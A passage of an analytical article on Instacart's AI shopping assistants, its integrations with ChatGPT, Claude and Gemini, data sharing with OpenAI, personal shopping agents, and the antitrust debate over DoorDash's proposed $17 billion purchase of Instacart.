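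OpenAI said in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version hadn't been flexible enough, and that it would let merchants use their own checkouts while it worked on helping people find products. Sales had also been weak. Shopifreaks put the share of people who completed a purchase at under 1%, compared with an industry average of 3% to 4%. Walmart's products sold inside ChatGPT converted at a third the rate of those customers had to click through to buy. These may have been different products, so the checkout may not explain the whole gap.

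Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive who disclosed that result, had introduced Smart Shop while at Instacart. He thought customers were afraid of receiving five boxes when they wanted everything in one. That explanation doesn't fit Instacart well, because its ChatGPT app put a whole grocery order in one cart and one delivery. Instacart told Modern Retail that it sent customers to its own site so that it could account for current stock, prices, replacements, diets and budgets.

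That reason is plausible, since buying groceries involves more decisions at checkout than buying a vase from Etsy. Customers have to pick a delivery time, choose replacements and set a tip. But Instacart also has a commercial reason to want customers on its own site, where it can show them ads. Marshal Cohen of the research firm Circana told Modern Retail that a retailer that lets someone else control its customers risks becoming a "commodity-based business".

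### What Instacart keeps from OpenAI

Data is part of the same struggle for control. Hamburger said that Instacart shares less data with OpenAI than with its own assistant because data should remain "a competitive advantage" for Instacart and its retailers. If ChatGPT had a household's complete order history, it could recommend the right coffee and send the customer to any store that sells it.

This seems to conflict with Kundu's statements that carts in Claude and Gemini reflect a household's usual brands, diet and preferred replacements. Both can be true if Instacart does the personalisation on its own computers. For example, Claude could send a search for "coffee", and Instacart could use the customer's order history to list their usual brand first. Claude would receive the list of products but not the order history.

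The two tools in Anthropic's directory fit this design, since neither looks up past orders. Instacart hasn't said exactly what it withholds. Hamburger mentioned only OpenAI, so Anthropic and Google may have different arrangements.

Withholding the history protects customers only partly, because if a customer builds a cart in ChatGPT every week, the conversations become a record of what the household buys.

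### Agents that use the customer's own accounts

Some newer agents may not need a special connection. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. Fortune reported that month that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta offers a competing agent called Muse.

One argument that such agents will bypass store apps is that they can do more than shop. An agent with access to a family's email and calendar might notice that grandparents are visiting on Saturday and plan a bigger dinner. It could also build the same cart on Instacart's and Kroger's sites, add the fees and recommend the cheaper one. Clementine asks the customer to choose a retailer first, and neither Instacart nor Kroger has much reason to tell customers that the same cart is cheaper on another company's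 site.

An agent that signs in as the customer may also be able to read the customer's past orders, including those that Instacart wouldn't give OpenAI directly. Instacart could restrict such agents, but it might then lose the orders they place. It was an early contributor to Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites on a person's behalf.

Customers who bypass Instacart's app may still need the company, because someone has to pick and deliver their groceries. In *Instacart is now available in Claude*, Kundu compares Instacart to the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use, and calls Instacart the grocery "infrastructure layer" for AI. The comparison could worry Instacart's advertisers, since hardly anyone sees the Domain Name System at work. If an agent placed an order without the customer seeing an ad, Instacart might earn only about 70%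 of its usual revenue from that order.

There is little evidence so far that many people buy groceries this way. Instacart told Modern Retail in March that AI agents produced only a very small percentage of its orders, and Instant Checkout did badly despite ChatGPT's large audience. But Instacart said this before it connected to Claude and Gemini and before Dots existed, and we can't infer much from either result about an agent that can handle the whole job. Households that order the same things every week seem most likely to let an agent do their shopping, while people who enjoy choosing dinner or need to read every label seem least likely.

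### DoorDash's offer

On 29 October 2026, DoorDash agreed to buy Instacart for $65 a share, or about $17 billion. That was 26% above Instacart's share price on 22 October, the last trading day before reports of a possible deal. Instacart's board approved the agreement unanimously.

Shareholders can choose $65 in cash, 0.3372 DoorDash shares, or a mixture, but DoorDash will pay at least 75% of the total in cash. Rijo (2026), in *DoorDash agrees to buy Instacart for $17bn, closing as late as 2028*, calculates that this means at least $12.75 billion. DoorDash will use its own cash and borrow the rest, and it can't abandon the purchase just because it fails to borrow the money.

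DoorDash and Instacart expect to complete the deal at the end of 2027 or in the first half of 2028. Instacart's shareholders have to approve it first, and it has to pass antitrust reviews in the United States, Canada and Israel.

DoorDash says Instacart customers could order from more than 50,000 additional stores. People who belong to both companies' delivery programmes would pay one fee instead of two, saving an estimated $100 million a year in total. *DoorDash offers $17 billion for Instacart* (Durbin, 2026) lists each membership at $9.99 a month, so the estimate implies that about 830,000 people now pay for both, or more if many have cheaper annual plans.

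DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, argues that the deal would help local grocers compete with the largest companies. Walmart takes 21% of US grocery spending, and Costco and Amazon take 8% each, according to figures Durbin cites from the research firm Numerator. Apoorva Mehta, who founded Instacart and left in 2023, also supports combining it with DoorDash, arguing that people have 21 meals a week to plan and that groceries and restaurant delivery each cover only some of them.

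### The argument over competition

Opponents instead cite Consumer Edge, another research firm, which found that DoorDash takes 59% of spending on US delivery platforms, Uber Eats just under 20%, and Instacart 18%. Five years ago, DoorDash had 44% and Instacart 26%.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. With these figures, the merger would raise the total from about 4,200 to 6,300. Under guidelines published in 2023, the US antitrust agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the total by more than 100 points to above 1,800. This deal would far exceed both thresholds, although companies can try to rebut the presumption.

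The result depends on what counts as the market. The three companies' shares total nearly 97%, so the figures must leave out most of what people order directly from Walmart or Amazon. The figures also include restaurant meals, DoorDash's original business, so the combined 77% isn't a share of grocery delivery. The merged company would look much smaller than Walmart if the market included all grocery shopping, but Instacart's share might be higher than 18% if the market included only apps that deliver from many supermarkets. Regulators will probably spend much of their review deciding how to define the market.

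Godoy (2026) reported in *DoorDash-Instacart deal appears illegal, top Senate Democrats tell DOJ* that four Democratic senators told the Justice Department on 3 December that the deal appears to violate antitrust law. Cory Booker, the senior Democrat on the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, wrote that the merged company would account for more than 77% of spending on delivery apps. The senators said it would be able to raise fees and lower wages. The Justice Department had earlier declined to comment, but said it would "continue to prioritize affordability".

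Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up* reports that antitrust specialists also expect significant scrutiny, partly because the FTC had just begun a study of personalised pricing that covers both companies.

Grocers would lose some bargaining power in a merger, because a chain that dislikes Instacart's commission can now threaten to give more business to DoorDash. DoorDash promises that grocers can keep working with any delivery platform, but Uber Eats would be the only other large one in Consumer Edge's figures. Randall Sargent, who advises retailers at the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, told Durbin that consolidation tends to be worse for consumers. He also expects the merged company to attract more advertising, because it could show food brands what people order for lunch as well as what they put in their grocery carts.

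Grocers that run their websites on Instacart's software have a further problem. Ethan Litwin, an antitrust lawyer, warned that DoorDash could cut off rivals or watch competitors' prices and discounts in real time. Instacart's promise about Cart Assistant doesn't address these risks, because it covers customers' chats, orders and preferences. Whoever runs a grocer's online store also needs the grocer's prices. Grocers have been less prominent in coverage of the deal than lawyers, consultants and politicians.

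Workers face a similar loss of choice. A shopper who thinks Instacart is offering too little for an order can turn it down and look for work on DoorDash, but after the merger one company would set pay on both. Litwin said the two are among only three major buyers of this kind of labour in many places. DoorDash promises that Instacart's shoppers will keep their flexible hours and the information they use to choose orders, and will be able to take DoorDash orders too. It expects them to have more chances to earn, but its published commitments don't include a minimum pay rate. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Urged to Prevent 'Two of the Biggest Ripoff Machines'* (2026) accused both companies of denying workers fair pay and benefits for years.

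### Two assistants under one owner

DoorDash expects to keep Instacart's brand, its app and the technology it sells to grocers, so the Instacart app will probably still have some kind of assistant. DoorDash hasn't said whether it will be Clementine. Since the companies have to stay separate until the deal closes, Clementine and Ask DoorDash should compete for at least another year.

After that, DoorDash could keep two distinct assistants or run both from one system, much as Instacart does with Clementine and Cart Assistant. One system would be cheaper to maintain and could use both companies' order histories. A household that orders takeaway on DoorDash and groceries on Instacart might get a better meal plan, but one company would then have a nearly complete record of what the household eats.

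The overlap extends to what the two companies sell to businesses. JBizNews' *DoorDash Lets Customers Use Photos, Prompts to Order Food and Book Reservations* reports that DoorDash has suggested it might turn the technology behind Ask DoorDash into a business product. If that product were for grocers, it would compete with Cart Assistant. A grocer deciding whether to adopt Cart Assistant therefore has to consider who will own it in 2028, and whether the new owner will want to maintain both products.
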